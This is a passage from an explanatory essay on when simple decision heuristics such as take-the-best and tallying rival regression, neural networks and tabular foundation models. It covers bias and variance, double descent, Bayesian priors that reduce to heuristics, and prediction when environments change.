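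Dominance also makes it hard to tell from accuracy alone whether take-the-best suits an environment better than other simple rules. In the earlier 20 data sets, using at most five cues each, Hogarth and Karelaia found simple dominance in 54% of pairs on average and identical profiles in another 13%. The simple rules they compared could differ only on the remaining third. They also tested a crude rule that picks the dominant option if there is one and guesses otherwise. It got 68% of new pairs right, and take-the-best and tallying were only 3 or 4 percentage points better. So most of take-the-best's success on these data sets comes from pairs that any sensible rule gets right.

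It is also unclear whether the data sets resemble the choices people face. Hogarth and Karelaia raise this question and answer, "We simply do not know." These studies compare every object with every other, including the best with the worst. Someone deciding between the last two houses on a shortlist has probably already dropped any that were worse in every respect. Dominance would be less common in such choices, and the weights would matter more.

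Artificial environments can have these structures too. *Bounded Rationality for Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter, describes how research on simple heuristics led to a method that cuts the average number of options per move in Tetris from 17 to 1. But researchers designed that method using what they knew about heuristics, so the result doesn't show that a program would find the method unaided.

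### Same choices from different procedures

When the weights are noncompensatory and the cues have two values, take-the-best and the weighted sum make the same choice for every combination of cue values. If a person uses one rule and a machine uses the other, an observer can't tell which is which from their choices alone, even by switching cues between their two values. The observer would have to see which cues each of them looks up or examine the machine's calculations. Cues with intermediate values could also distinguish the rules, as in the example where a lead of 0.1 on the top cue was too small to outweigh the second cue.

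As in the thought experiment, a reward for correct choices then doesn't favor the person's procedure over the machine's. It also doesn't determine the machine's weights, because weights of 27, 9, 3 and 1 lead to the same choices as weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1.

Where the rules disagree, a reward for accuracy pushes a machine that knows the true weights towards the weighted sum. With the original cues in Şimşek's data sets, the first discriminating cue led to a different choice from the weighted sum in about 15% of pairs in the median data set, and relying on it was usually somewhat less accurate. In a few data sets the single cue did better than the weighted sum, by up to 11%. This can happen because Şimşek had to estimate the weights. With the true weights and the kind of noise assumed at the start, take-the-best can match the weighted sum on average but not beat it.

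Noise weakens the pressure to adopt any particular rule. Hogarth and Karelaia simulated an environment with four cues and noncompensatory weights, in which the rules had to learn from half of the 16 options. Without noise, take-the-best got 91% of the new pairs right and tallying got 73%. With moderate noise, the figures were 62% and 60%, and a learner would need thousands of comparisons to detect such a small difference reliably. A machine might therefore keep using whichever rule it started with, even in an environment that slightly favours another. But if it had to estimate weights from few observations, errors in those estimates could still give it a reason to stop at one cue.

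## Why simple rules do well when data are scarce

Suppose many copies of a program each learn from a different random sample of 20 cities and then predict the population of the same new city. Their predictions will differ because the samples do, and their average may also differ from the true population. Statisticians use these two kinds of error to explain how a rule that ignores information can predict better than one that uses all of it.

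### Bias, variance and noise

Let $f(x)$ be the true average criterion value of options with cue values $x$, and let $\hat f(x)$ be what a learner predicts after seeing one random sample. Across all samples of the same size, the expected squared error is

$$E\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big] = \big(E[\hat f(x)] - f(x)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big[\hat f(x)\big] + \sigma^2.$$

Bias is the gap between the average prediction and the truth, and is squared in the formula. Variance measures how widely the predictions from different samples scatter around their average. Noise, $\sigma^2$, is the part of the criterion that no rule can predict from these cues.

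A single cue illustrates the trade-off between bias and variance. Suppose the cue's true weight is 0.6. A learner that always sets the weight to 1, as tallying does, has a bias of 0.4 and no variance, so its squared error is 0.16 however much data it sees. A second learner estimates the weight from $n$ observations, with no bias and a variance of $4/n$. Its expected squared error is 0.40 after 10 observations, 0.16 after 25 and 0.04 after 100. With fewer than 25 observations, the fixed weight therefore has the lower expected error.

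The same thing happens with whole curves. Gigerenzer and Brighton invented a place whose temperature over the year follows a cubic curve, and drew noisy samples of 30 days. A quadratic curve predicted the other days better than a polynomial of degree 10, even though only the latter can match the cubic's shape. The more flexible curve followed the noise in each sample, a problem known as overfitting.

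Rules with more numbers to estimate usually have more variance. For ordinary regression on $n$ observations with $k$ independent, normally distributed cues and no constant term, the variance averages $\sigma^2 k/(n-k-1)$. With 20 observations, that is $0.36\sigma^2$ for five cues and $1.11\sigma^2$ for ten, while with 100 observations it is $0.05\sigma^2$ for five cues. A slightly different sample nearly always changes a regression weight, but it often leaves a cue's direction or the order of the cues unchanged.

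The formula applies to numerical predictions. In a paired comparison, a biased prediction still gives the right choice if it puts the two options in the right order. Tallying's wrong weights therefore do less harm when someone compares the populations of two cities than when they estimate each one.

*The bias bias* (Brighton and Gigerenzer, 2015) argues that researchers worry about bias and neglect variance. In one of its examples, the managers' rule for spotting inactive customers, used with the managers' own cut-off periods, correctly classified 83% of clothing, 77% of airline and 77% of music customers. A statistical model that had learned from 40 weeks of purchases correctly classified 75%, 74% and 77%. In another example, which covered seven investment problems, dividing money equally among the available funds ranked first out of 15 methods on one risk-adjusted measure of returns and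 fifth on another, although the other 14 methods had ten years of stock data to learn from.

Neither rule estimates anything from the sample, so neither has any variance. But the managers had chosen their cut-offs after years of dealing with customers, so their rule may reflect a lot of data that the statistical model was not fitted to.

A rule's variance depends on more than the number of quantities it has to learn. Brighton and Gigerenzer also tested a "greedy" version of take-the-best, which recalculates each cue's validity using only the pairs that earlier cues left undecided. Both versions learn one cue order and one direction per cue. The greedy version fit the training data better but was less accurate at predicting which of two new German cities is larger. One likely reason is that it judges each successive cue on fewer pairs.

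In an artificial environment with noncompensatory weights, however, the greedy version predicted better. This is surprising, because take-the-best makes the same choices there as the weighted sum when given the right cue order. The difficulty is learning that order, as the 16 profiles with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 illustrate. Over all pairs in which the last cue discriminates, its validity is only .56, because the cues with larger weights usually determine which option scores higher. Among pairs that tie on the other three cues, its validity is 1. The greedy learner uses only those tied pairs to assess the last cue, while the ordinary one uses every pair in which the cue discriminates and can easily get its direction wrong. An environment that suits take-the-best when the cues are already known may therefore be a bad one in which to learn them.

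### Learning from a handful of pairs

How much data does a simple rule need? Şimşek and Buckmann, in *Learning From Small Samples* (2015), worked this out for the direction of a single cue. Suppose the cue points to the correct option in a share $p$ of pairs, with $p$ above .5. The learner sees a few independent pairs and adopts whichever direction was right more often, tossing a coin if there is a tie. If it finds the correct direction with probability $e$, its expected accuracy on a new pair is

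$$pe + (1-p)(1-e).$$

After one training pair, $e$ equals $p$, so the expected accuracy is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. For a cue with $p = 0.8$, that is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. After three pairs, $e = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.896$ and the accuracy is about 0.74. Unlimited data would raise it to 0.80. A second pair does not improve expected accuracy, because it either agrees with the first or produces a tie.

Dividing the accuracy after one pair by its maximum, $p$, gives $2p - 2 + 1/p$. This is lowest at $p = 1/\sqrt{2}$ (about .71), where it equals $2\sqrt{2} - 2 \approx 0.83$. One pair is therefore enough for at least about 83% of the accuracy that the cue can provide.

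That figure makes learning look faster than it is, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. Learning from one pair provides a fraction $2p - 1$ of the possible improvement over guessing, which is 60% for a cue with $p = 0.8$ but only 20% for one with $p = 0.6$. Weak cues take much longer to learn, although getting their direction wrong reduces accuracy less.

Ranking two cues is slower. If their directions are known and their success rates are 0.8 and 0.6, ranking them from a single pair gives the right order with a probability of 0.6. Relying on the cue ranked first then gives an expected accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.70 for picking a cue at random. Ordering a long list takes even more work, and critics have raised this as an objection to take-the-best.

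Şimşek and Buckmann then compared five methods on 63 data sets, most of them from the earlier studies of 20 and 51 data sets. Each method learned from half the objects in a data set and was tested on pairs from the other half. Logistic regression uses a weighted sum, with weights chosen to predict which option wins, and CART builds a decision tree in which later questions can depend on earlier answers.

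| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.747 |
| CART | 0.746 |
| Take-the-best | 0.743 |
| Single best cue | 0.734 |
| Tallying | 0.725 |

The gaps are small. In 1,000 comparisons, logistic regression would make four more correct choices than take-the-best and 22 more than tallying. In many data sets, take-the-best was also nearly the same as the single-cue rule, because the researchers left numerical cues as numbers. Two options seldom have exactly the same value on such a cue, so take-the-best rarely uses more than the first cue on its list.

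Tallying came last when the methods had half the objects to learn from, but it was generally the most accurate when data were very scarce. Şimşek and Buckmann found this in a separate test, in which they added training pairs one at a time and never used the same object twice. Tallying may do well at the start because the other cues can outvote one whose direction the learner has got wrong, whereas a one-reason rule depends on having picked a good cue.

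So a person and a program that each chose the best of these five methods could choose different ones if their samples differed in size.

### The contests with regression and neural networks

The 20 data sets on which take-the-best beat regression come from a 1999 study by Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein. Each method learned from half the objects and predicted the other half. Regression fit the training half best, but on new pairs take-the-best got 71% right, tallying 69% and regression 68%.

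Those figures are for yes-or-no cues. *Ignoring information in binary choice with continuous variables* (Hogarth and Karelaia, 2004) reports that take-the-best and regression both got 76% right when they could use the exact numbers. Turning the numbers into yes-or-no cues had lowered regression's score by eight points and take-the-best's by five, which accounts for the whole difference between them. A tie is still impressive for such a simple rule, but it isn't evidence that a program with the exact numbers would do better to ignore most of them.

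The data sets also had few objects for each cue, which puts regression at a disadvantage. Hogarth and Karelaia had warned a year earlier that regression on small samples becomes a "straw man" because its weights are too unreliable for a meaningful comparison.

*Fast, frugal, and rational* (Chater, Oaksford and colleagues, 2003) compared take-the-best with stronger methods on the German city problem: a small neural network, a decision-tree method and two methods that compare each new pair with stored examples. Take-the-best matched or beat them all when the training set was small, up to about 40% of the available data, but fell slightly behind with more data. Because all the methods performed so similarly, Chater and colleagues concluded that the task was a poor way of telling them apart.

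However, they tested each method on all 6,806 ordered pairs of cities, including the pairs it had learned from, which rewards memorising. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that when Henry Brighton repeated the comparison in 2006 and tested the methods only on new cities, take-the-best came out ahead at every sample size. Brighton's is the better test of prediction, so the finding that take-the-best wins only on small samples doesn't hold for this problem. But there are only 83 cities, so most statisticians would call all of these samples small, and the result doesn't show what would happen with thousands of cities.

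A footnote in Chater and colleagues' article notes that Peter Juslin and Magnus Persson had found that ridge regression beat take-the-best on the city problem when there was little data. Ridge regression uses every cue but penalises large weights, which reduces variance but adds some bias. Ordinary regression was therefore a weak comparison, and a learner can guard against overfitting without ignoring any cue. Paula Parpart and colleagues later explored this possibility more generally, as Collins describes in *In contrast to less-is-more claims, ignoring information is rarely, if ever optimal*.

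### One cue or several

Tallying and one-reason rules both reduce variance, but they suit different environments. Hogarth and Karelaia derived the conditions for numerical cues, all scaled to have the same spread. Their version of tallying averages the cue values instead of counting votes. Let $r_1$ be the correlation between the best cue and the criterion, $\bar r_y$ the average of all $k$ cues' correlations with the criterion, and $\bar r_x$ the average correlation between cues. In general, the best cue alone predicts more accurately than tallying when

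$$r_1 > \frac{\bar r_y}{\sqrt{\big(1+(k-1)\bar r_x\big)/k}}.$$

The right-hand side is the correlation between the averaged cues and the criterion. Suppose three cues have correlations of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 with the criterion, for an average of 0.4. If the cues are unrelated to each other, the right-hand side is 0.69 and tallying is more accurate. If the cues correlate at 0.5, it is 0.49 and the single cue is more accurate. With normally distributed cues, the single cue gives the correct choice in 70% of pairs in both cases, while tallying falls from 74% to 66%. When cues overlap, the weaker ones mostly repeat information in the best one, so adding them mainly reduces the best cue's influence on the choice.

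The comparison with regression also involves the sample size. Let $R^2$ be the share of variation in the criterion that a regression accounts for in its own training data. Hogarth and Karelaia correct this for overfitting, and the single cue should win when

$$r_1^2 > 1 - (1-R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-k}.$$

Suppose $r_1$ is 0.6, so that $r_1^2$ is 0.36, and a regression on three cues has an $R^2$ of 0.40. With ten observations, the corrected $R^2$ is 0.23, so the single cue predicts better, but with 100 observations it is 0.39, so regression predicts better. The cues and their relation to the criterion can be the same in both cases.

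Simulations supported these conditions. In each run, the rules learned from ten observations and then compared pairs from another ten. Here are two environments with five cues and an equally wide spread of cue correlations with the criterion:

| Average correlation between cues | Single cue | Tallying | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72% | 82% | 84% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 67% | 78% |

Even the corrected formula overestimated regression's accuracy. In one environment it predicted that regression would get 70% of new pairs right, but the actual figure was 62%. Still, regression beat both simple rules in the first row of the table, with only ten observations and five cues, so scarce data alone don't guarantee that a simple rule will do better.

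### Very large networks

The largest neural networks often predict very well, even though many have far more weights than training examples, so more weights don't always mean more variance. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off*, described a pattern they called double descent. As a model grows, its error on new data first falls and then rises, as in the classical account. The error peaks when the model is just big enough to fit its training data perfectly, then falls again as the model grows further, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

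Plain linear regression can produce this pattern too. Suppose a learner has 20 observations, and the criterion depends on five independent cues whose squared weights add up to 1, plus noise with a variance of 1. Any further cues are irrelevant, but the learner doesn't know that. When several sets of weights fit the data perfectly, it picks the set with the smallest sum of squares. Standard formulas give the following errors, leaving out the noise:

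| Number of weights | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 18 | 0 | 18.00 | 18.00 |
| 22 | 0.09 | 20.00 | 20.09 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

A learner with about 20 weights has almost no alternative ways to fit the data perfectly, and it needs some very large weights to reproduce the noise. With 1,000 weights, countless combinations fit perfectly, and the one with the smallest weights overall spreads the noise across so many of them that it hardly affects new predictions.

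More data can increase the error near the peak. With 22 weights and only ten observations, the total error would be 1.45 instead of 20.09. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran et al., 2019) found that extra training examples could also make real neural networks perform worse in this range. A suitable penalty on large weights can remove the peak.

The split into bias, variance and noise still holds, because it is a mathematical identity. In the table, variance stops rising with the number of weights and starts to fall. Brighton and Gigerenzer had already pointed out that adding complexity can reduce variance, for instance by combining the forecasts of several models. But double descent means that defenders of heuristics can't assume a network must overfit a small sample just because it is huge.

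Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that double descent is not peculiar to neural networks and that older theory can explain it. The explanation relies on what Wilson calls soft inductive biases, meaning that the learner can represent very complicated patterns but prefers simpler ones that fit the data equally well. On this view, simplicity still matters for prediction, but it can come from the learner's preferences and doesn't require a rule with few parts, so a network could prefer simple patterns and still use every cue.

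In the table, the learner with five weights has by far the lowest error, and the one with 1,000 does no better than a learner that ignores every cue, so the table doesn't show that bigger models are better either. The example is unfavourable to large models because all the added cues are irrelevant. In images and text, additional features often carry information, and a network's design may suit the material. We can't tell from the contests described above whether comparing cities or houses is more like the example in the table or more like working with images and text. The neural network that Chater and colleagues tested had only two hidden units, the elements between its inputs and its output.

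When an AI system has plenty of data on a stable problem, the argument that simple rules do well because data are scarce mostly no longer applies. With ten cues and a million records, the variance of ordinary regression is about $0.00001\sigma^2$. Not estimating weights therefore gains almost nothing, and the bias of tallying does not shrink with more data.

The case for AI systems arriving at human heuristics is stronger when they also have few relevant examples, as with a new product or a very rare disease. Even then, a system might use helpful assumptions learned from other problems, as tabular foundation models do after training on many artificial data tables. With only 20 cases, a person and a program would both have reason to keep variance low, but the person might ignore some cues while the program might give all of them cautious weights.

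## Is it ever best to ignore information?

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, argue that a learner does best by using every cue and weighting the cues cautiously. They reject the claim that minds would gain nothing from complex strategies even if computation were free. They accept that take-the-best and tallying sometimes beat ordinary regression, but attribute this to regression fitting small samples too closely.

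### Ridge regression

Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights to ordinary regression. In a paired comparison, let a cue be 1 if it favours the first option, −1 if it favours the second and 0 if it doesn't discriminate. Let the outcome $y$ be 1 if the first option is higher on the criterion and −1 if the second is. Ridge regression then minimises

$$\sum_i \Big(y_i - \sum_j w_j x_{ij}\Big)^2 + \theta \sum_j w_j^2.$$

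The first part measures how badly the weights fit the data, and the second grows with the size of the weights. With $\theta = 0$ this is ordinary regression. As $\theta$ increases, the weights shrink towards zero.

The penalty amounts to a prior. Suppose a learner believes, before seeing any data, that each weight comes from a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation $\eta$, and that the outcomes contain normally distributed noise with variance $\sigma^2$. By Bayes' rule, the log probability of a set of weights after seeing the data is, up to a constant,

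$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i \Big(y_i - \sum_j w_j x_{ij}\Big)^2 - \frac{1}{2\eta^2}\sum_j w_j^2.$$

Multiplying this by $-2\sigma^2$ gives the ridge formula with $\theta = \sigma^2/\eta^2$, so the ridge weights are the most probable ones. When $\eta$ is small, the learner is confident that the weights are near zero, so the penalty is large.

The cue with a true weight of 0.6 from the previous section shows why a compromise between prior and data can beat both. A learner could average the fixed weight of 1 (squared error 0.16) and the estimate from $n$ observations (expected error $4/n$), giving a share $\lambda$ to the fixed weight, for an expected error of

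$$0.16\lambda^2 + \frac{4}{n}(1-\lambda)^2.$$

After 25 observations, the fixed weight and the estimate do equally well, and an equal mix of the two halves the error to 0.08. Giving the data a little influence always lowers the expected error, unless the fixed weight is exactly right.

### From regression to tallying

A stronger prior in ridge regression makes all the weights small, but their relative sizes still depend on how well each cue predicts the outcome in the training data, so it doesn't produce tallying on its own. Parpart and colleagues therefore also assume that the learner knows the direction of every cue. They cut off the half of each prior that has the wrong sign and call the result the half-ridge model.

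As $\eta$ approaches zero, the learner's belief about each weight is more and more concentrated near zero. Before the cut, the centre of that belief shrinks in proportion to $\eta^2$ and its spread in proportion to $\eta$, so the centre shrinks faster. Dividing all the weights by $\eta$ changes no choice, because only their relative sizes matter. After this rescaling, the centre goes to 0 and the spread to 1 for every cue. With the wrong sign ruled out, what remains is the positive half of a standard normal distribution, so

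$$E\left[\frac{w_j}{\eta}\right] \to \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.80 \quad \text{for every cue } j.$$

The ratio of any two weights therefore approaches 1, which gives tallying, and in the limit the training data have no influence.

Here is an invented example with 20 training pairs and three unrelated cues that discriminate in every pair. The first cue is right in 16 pairs and each of the others in 12, so ordinary regression gives them weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. With a noise variance of 1, the half-ridge model gives these average weights:

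| $\eta$ | First cue | Each other cue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.574 | 0.264 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.123 | 0.086 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.0084 | 0.0081 | 1.04 |

Suppose the first cue favours option A and the other two favour B. With $\eta = 1$, the model selects A, by 0.574 to 0.528. With $\eta = 0.1$, it selects B, as tallying would, by about 0.17 to 0.12.

### From regression to take-the-best

Lasso regression, which penalises the absolute size of the weights and often sets some of them to exactly zero, looks like a natural route to take-the-best. Parpart, Jones and Love (2014), in *Heuristics as a special case of Bayesian Inference*, had linked the two. By 2018 they had found that lasso regression also ends in tallying when the learner knows the cue directions. Their second model instead suppresses what regression learns about the overlap between cues:

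1. Make one copy of the outcome for each cue, and let every cue help to predict every copy.
2. Penalise a cue's weights on the other cues' copies, but not the weight on its own copy.
3. To compare two options, calculate a prediction for each copy and follow the one furthest from zero.

Without a penalty, the model's prediction for every copy is the same as ordinary regression's. With an infinite penalty, each copy depends only on its own cue. That cue's weight is the number of pairs it predicts correctly minus the number it predicts incorrectly, divided by their total, which equals $2v - 1$, where $v$ is the cue's validity. The prediction furthest from zero then comes from the most valid cue that discriminates, so the model makes the same choice as take-the-best.

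For the invented cities A and B from the beginning, the validities of .91, .87, .78 and .56 become predictions of 0.82 for A, 0.74 for B, 0.56 for B and 0.12 for A. The model selects A using only the exposition cue. If both cities had been exposition sites, that cue's prediction would be 0 and the model would select B using the football cue.

This derivation is less convincing than the one for tallying. The prior makes the model ignore overlap, but its reliance on a single cue comes from step 3, which the researchers added. If step 3 instead counted how many copies favour each option, the same prior would lead to tallying. Parpart and colleagues also acknowledge that the model is misspecified, because it treats copies of one outcome as separate outcomes.

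### Tests on 20 data sets

Parpart and colleagues tested both models on the 20 data sets from the 1999 contest between take-the-best and regression, using yes-or-no cues. They trained the models on 10, 20 or 115 pairs and tested them on the remaining pairs, repeating this over 1,000 random splits and a wide range of prior strengths.

In the half-ridge model, an intermediate prior was more accurate than tallying in all 20 data sets and at every training size. Regression also beat tallying here, but Parpart and colleagues had supplied the correct cue directions, so regression couldn't get them wrong. When the models had to learn the directions from 10 or 20 pairs, tallying beat ordinary regression in 11 data sets and take-the-best beat it in 18. An intermediate prior still did best in the tallying version of the second model. In the take-the-best version, it did best in all 20 data sets according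 to the main text, but according to the appendix the best prior was only "usually" in the middle.

They also reanalysed one of the data sets, on house prices, to show how the amount of data affects whether take-the-best or ordinary regression predicts better. The data set has 22 houses, which make 231 pairs, and ten cues, including living space and the number of bedrooms. Take-the-best predicted better after training on 20 pairs, and regression predicted better after training on 100.

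In these tests, the same house could appear in both training and test pairs. When the researchers instead trained the models on all pairs from a few objects, accuracy fell by a few percentage points and the heuristics did slightly better relative to regression. The best prior strengths stayed roughly the same, so the main result doesn't depend on the sampling method.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers found the best strength for the prior by trying about 20 values on the test pairs. A learner with one small sample has to set the strength without the test answers. The best strength varied little with the amount of training data, but it differed between data sets.

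### A learner that comes close

Bayes' rule gives a more general reason to expect this pattern. If a learner's prior matches the way its problems arise and it has unlimited computation, more information cannot lower its average accuracy. A less-is-more effect can then appear only in comparison with a weaker method, such as ordinary regression.

In the earlier thought experiment with 20 cities, a program with the right prior would start with nearly equal weights if it could rely only on cue directions. It would let the weights differ as it saw more cities. It would make many of the same choices as a person who tallies, but use more information and follow different steps. Such a program can discard information without making worse choices only when the heuristic already makes the best ones, for example when the true weights are equal or, for yes-or-no cues, noncompensatory.

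A Bayesian learner can come close to take-the-best without adopting the rule itself. In *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic*, Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski (2019) gave equal prior probability to every possible order and direction of the cues. Nine cues allow $9! \times 2^9$ combinations, about 186 million, so their program samples the probable ones and averages their predictions when it compares two options. It matched or beat ordinary take-the-best on four data sets, and beat logistic regression on three of them. Each sampled version decides on one cue, but that cue can differ between versions, so the average may depend on several. Even a learner that considers only versions of take-the-best would therefore not rely on a single cue order unless the data clearly favoured one.

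People may not use these heuristics either. Parpart and colleagues suggest that people might use all the cues with suitably reduced weights, and that take-the-best or tallying fits their choices only because it closely approximates this strategy. If so, people and AI systems could still arrive at similar methods, but these would not be the heuristics psychologists have described.

### If the right prior is unknown

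A defender of ecological rationality can reply that the right prior is known only in artificial problems, where a researcher has generated the data. Someone comparing houses cannot look up how cue weights vary across housing markets. *Cognitive success* argues more broadly that no method of learning from experience is reliable, or even optimal, in every environment. It presents ecological rationality as a natural response, since methods can still suit particular environments.

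The reply is correct about the prior, but it applies to heuristics too. Tallying also relies on the assumption that the cues matter about equally. In *Robust priors for regularized regression*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2022) acknowledge that choosing a heuristic closely resembles choosing a prior. A learner that doesn't know which prior is right therefore has the same problem when choosing a heuristic.

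A roughly suitable prior may be enough, as the cue with a true weight of 0.6 illustrates. Suppose a learner's prior is centred on 1, which is wrong, and has standard deviation $\tau$. Bayes' rule gives the fixed weight a share of

$$\lambda = \frac{4/n}{4/n + \tau^2},$$

which falls automatically as observations accumulate. With any $\tau$ between about 0.25 and 0.73, the learner has a lower expected error than both the fixed weight and the pure estimate, after 10 observations and also after 100. The learner can therefore be quite wrong about how far to trust its first guess and still gain from using the data.

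Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested a similar idea on real data. They changed the ridge penalty from $\theta\sum_j w_j^2$ to

$$\theta\sum_j (w_j - w_j^{\text{prior}})^2,$$

so that the weights shrink towards a heuristic instead of towards zero. For tallying, the prior weights were all the same size. For take-the-best, they doubled from each cue to the next more valid one, like the weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 used earlier. The models learned from 50 pairs in each of the same 20 data sets, and the researchers compared their accuracy at the best and worst values of $\theta$.

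With a very large penalty, ordinary ridge regression guessed, whereas the models with heuristic priors reduced to a sensible heuristic and so had much better worst-case accuracy. A prior made by shuffling the regression weights among the cues did not have this benefit, so the content of the heuristic mattered. The same pattern appeared when the models classified 478 breast tumours. The advantage may be small in practice because, as the researchers concede, users of ridge regression may rarely choose such large penalties.

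In *Regularization in directable environments with application to Tetris*, Lichtenberg and Şimşek (2019) built a related method that shrinks weights towards each other and becomes equal weighting when the penalty is infinite. When the cue directions were known, it outperformed existing linear methods, including ridge and lasso regression, on a wide range of problems. The idea predates modern machine learning, and *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019) describes early work on psychological tests that shrank regression weights towards their average.

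These methods give the ecological reply a more modest role. When data are scarce and the prior is uncertain, a learner can start with a heuristic and revise it later. An AI system that started with tallying might resemble a person at first and become less similar as it gathered data.

### Priors from synthetic tables

Tabular foundation models are a working example of learning with a broad prior. Researchers train these neural networks on many data tables so that the networks can predict missing entries in a new table without further training. In the city problem, each row would be a city, with a column for each cue and one for population. The network would receive the populations of some cities and predict the rest.

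The best-known family is TabPFN. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN*, explain how its developers trained the second version:

1. A program draws a random causal model, in which some variables influence others through neural networks or decision trees, with added noise.
2. It generates a table from that model, with one column as the target, and hides some of the target values.
3. TabPFN predicts the hidden values from the rest of the table, and the training procedure adjusts the network to give the true values a higher probability.

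The developers used about 130 million synthetic data sets. The ideal predictor for this training is Bayesian. Given a table $D$ and a new row $x$, it averages over every possible process $\pi$ that could have produced the table, weighted by how probable that process now is:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int \pi(y \mid x)\, p(\pi \mid D)\, d\pi.$$

TabPFN approximates this average in one pass through the network. Its developers set the prior by writing the program that generates the training tables, and the network learns from those tables how to make predictions. The developers have to choose what kinds of tables to generate, but they don't need to know the right prior for a given housing market.

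Developers revise their choice of prior when they find weaknesses. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that the preceding major version performed poorly on rapidly oscillating patterns, so the company changed the synthetic data to include them. This partly supports the ecological reply, since nobody knew the right prior at the outset. It also shows that developers can improve a prior by trial and error.

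Like heuristics, TabPFN can reduce variance while adding some bias. Zhang and colleagues used it to fill in missing outcomes before estimating the weights of a regression. In their simulations, this generally gave a smaller error than a specialised statistical method, because the estimates had more bias but much less variance. With extremely little data, TabPFN may act like a simple rule. McCarter (2025), in *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?*, gave an early version only one example of each category. Its predictions, averaged over 32 runs, resembled those of a rule that copies the category of the nearest example. But that rule uses every cue to measure distance, so it isn't a one-reason rule.

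*TabPFN* (2022) cautioned that its network "by no means works best on all datasets". Later versions are considerably stronger. TabPFN-3 (May 2026) beats carefully tuned boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, in over 80% of comparisons on a benchmark of 51 data sets. It can handle up to a million rows, and the company has since released TabPFN-3.5.

On smaller tables the results are good but less uniform:

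- *TabICLv2* (2026) presents a rival network that performs about as well as a late version of TabPFN-2.5 on tables with fewer than 10,000 rows.
- In *TabBioMed* (2026), a version of TabPFN-2.5 ranked first among 21 models on five biological data sets with 244 to 671 samples and over 13,000 features each. TabPFN versions also led on gene-activity data, where ridge regression was among the strongest older methods.
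- *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that TabPFN-3's relative lead over a boosted-tree method tended to shrink as tables grew. A prior should matter most when data are scarce, but the trend rests on only 21 data sets and has large exceptions.
- *Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports results for individual data sets with at most 10,000 rows. The measure is the share of pairs, each made up of one positive and one negative case, in which the model ranks the positive case higher. On a data set about piracy, logistic regression scored 0.770 and a basic TabPFN 0.604. On breast cancer data, TabPFN led by 0.885 to 0.852.

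McCarter likewise found that logistic regression slightly outperformed the first TabPFN on 57 cancer samples with 22,283 features, a dataset far outside the range TabPFN was designed for. A broad prior therefore wins on most tables, but a plain weighted sum with a more suitable prior can still beat it on some.

Tabular networks may also do something simpler than their size suggests. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) replaced half the processing layers in each of eight models with a single linear calculation. On the same pairwise measure, accuracy fell by at most 0.002 in the median data set. When only one layer was kept, most of the models lost the most accuracy on a data set whose answers follow a logical rule. However, the linear calculation works on the networks' internal values, so this result doesn't show that the networks compute a weighted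 sum of the original cues. The networks also spread their attention almost evenly over the training rows, very unlike a person who remembers a few telling cases.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of TabPFN or its successors with take-the-best or tallying. Researchers usually compare them with boosted trees, other networks and penalised regression. In the earlier comparison of five methods on 63 data sets, take-the-best did only slightly worse than logistic regression, so TabPFN would probably do slightly better than take-the-best when it could learn from half the objects. The result is harder to predict when there are only 10 or 20 pairs to learn from, where simple rules do best.

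A fair test would also have to decide which methods are given the cue directions. The half-ridge results show how much this can matter. The standard TabPFN-3 receives only numbers and categories, so it has no way to recognize that a column contains living space. Without training pairs, TabPFN can only guess, while a person can still tally if they know that larger houses usually cost more.

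## Prediction when the environment changes

In most of the contests described so far, the training and test cases came from the same data set. Outside these contests, decision makers often learn in one situation and must act in another. Gerd Gigerenzer argues that simple rules do best when the future differs from the past. If he is right, an AI system with millions of records might still do better with a simple rule, because many of its records would be out of date.

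### The stable-world principle

Gigerenzer's stable-world principle, described in *Psychological AI* (2023), is that complex algorithms work best on well-defined, stable problems with plenty of data, such as chess and Go, while human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty, whether or not data are plentiful. In *Staying Smart in a Smart World*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, he made the stronger claim that algorithms are "not good" when they have to predict the future.

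The principle relies on a distinction between risk and uncertainty. In a situation of risk, such as a lottery, the decider knows every possible outcome and its probability. Under uncertainty, the decider can't list all the possible outcomes, or the list changes in unexpected ways. (If the decider knows the outcomes but not their probabilities, decision theorists speak of ambiguity.)

Gigerenzer similarly distinguishes two kinds of test. In out-of-sample prediction, researchers draw the training and test cases at random from one population, as when a learner sees half of the German cities and makes predictions about the other half. In out-of-population prediction, the test cases come from a different place or a later time, so a pattern in the training data may no longer hold. In one such test that Gigerenzer reports, algorithms learned to predict cancer survival in one group of patients and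 then made predictions for another. Giving every cue the same weight, which requires no fitting of the weights, did as well as ridge and lasso regression.

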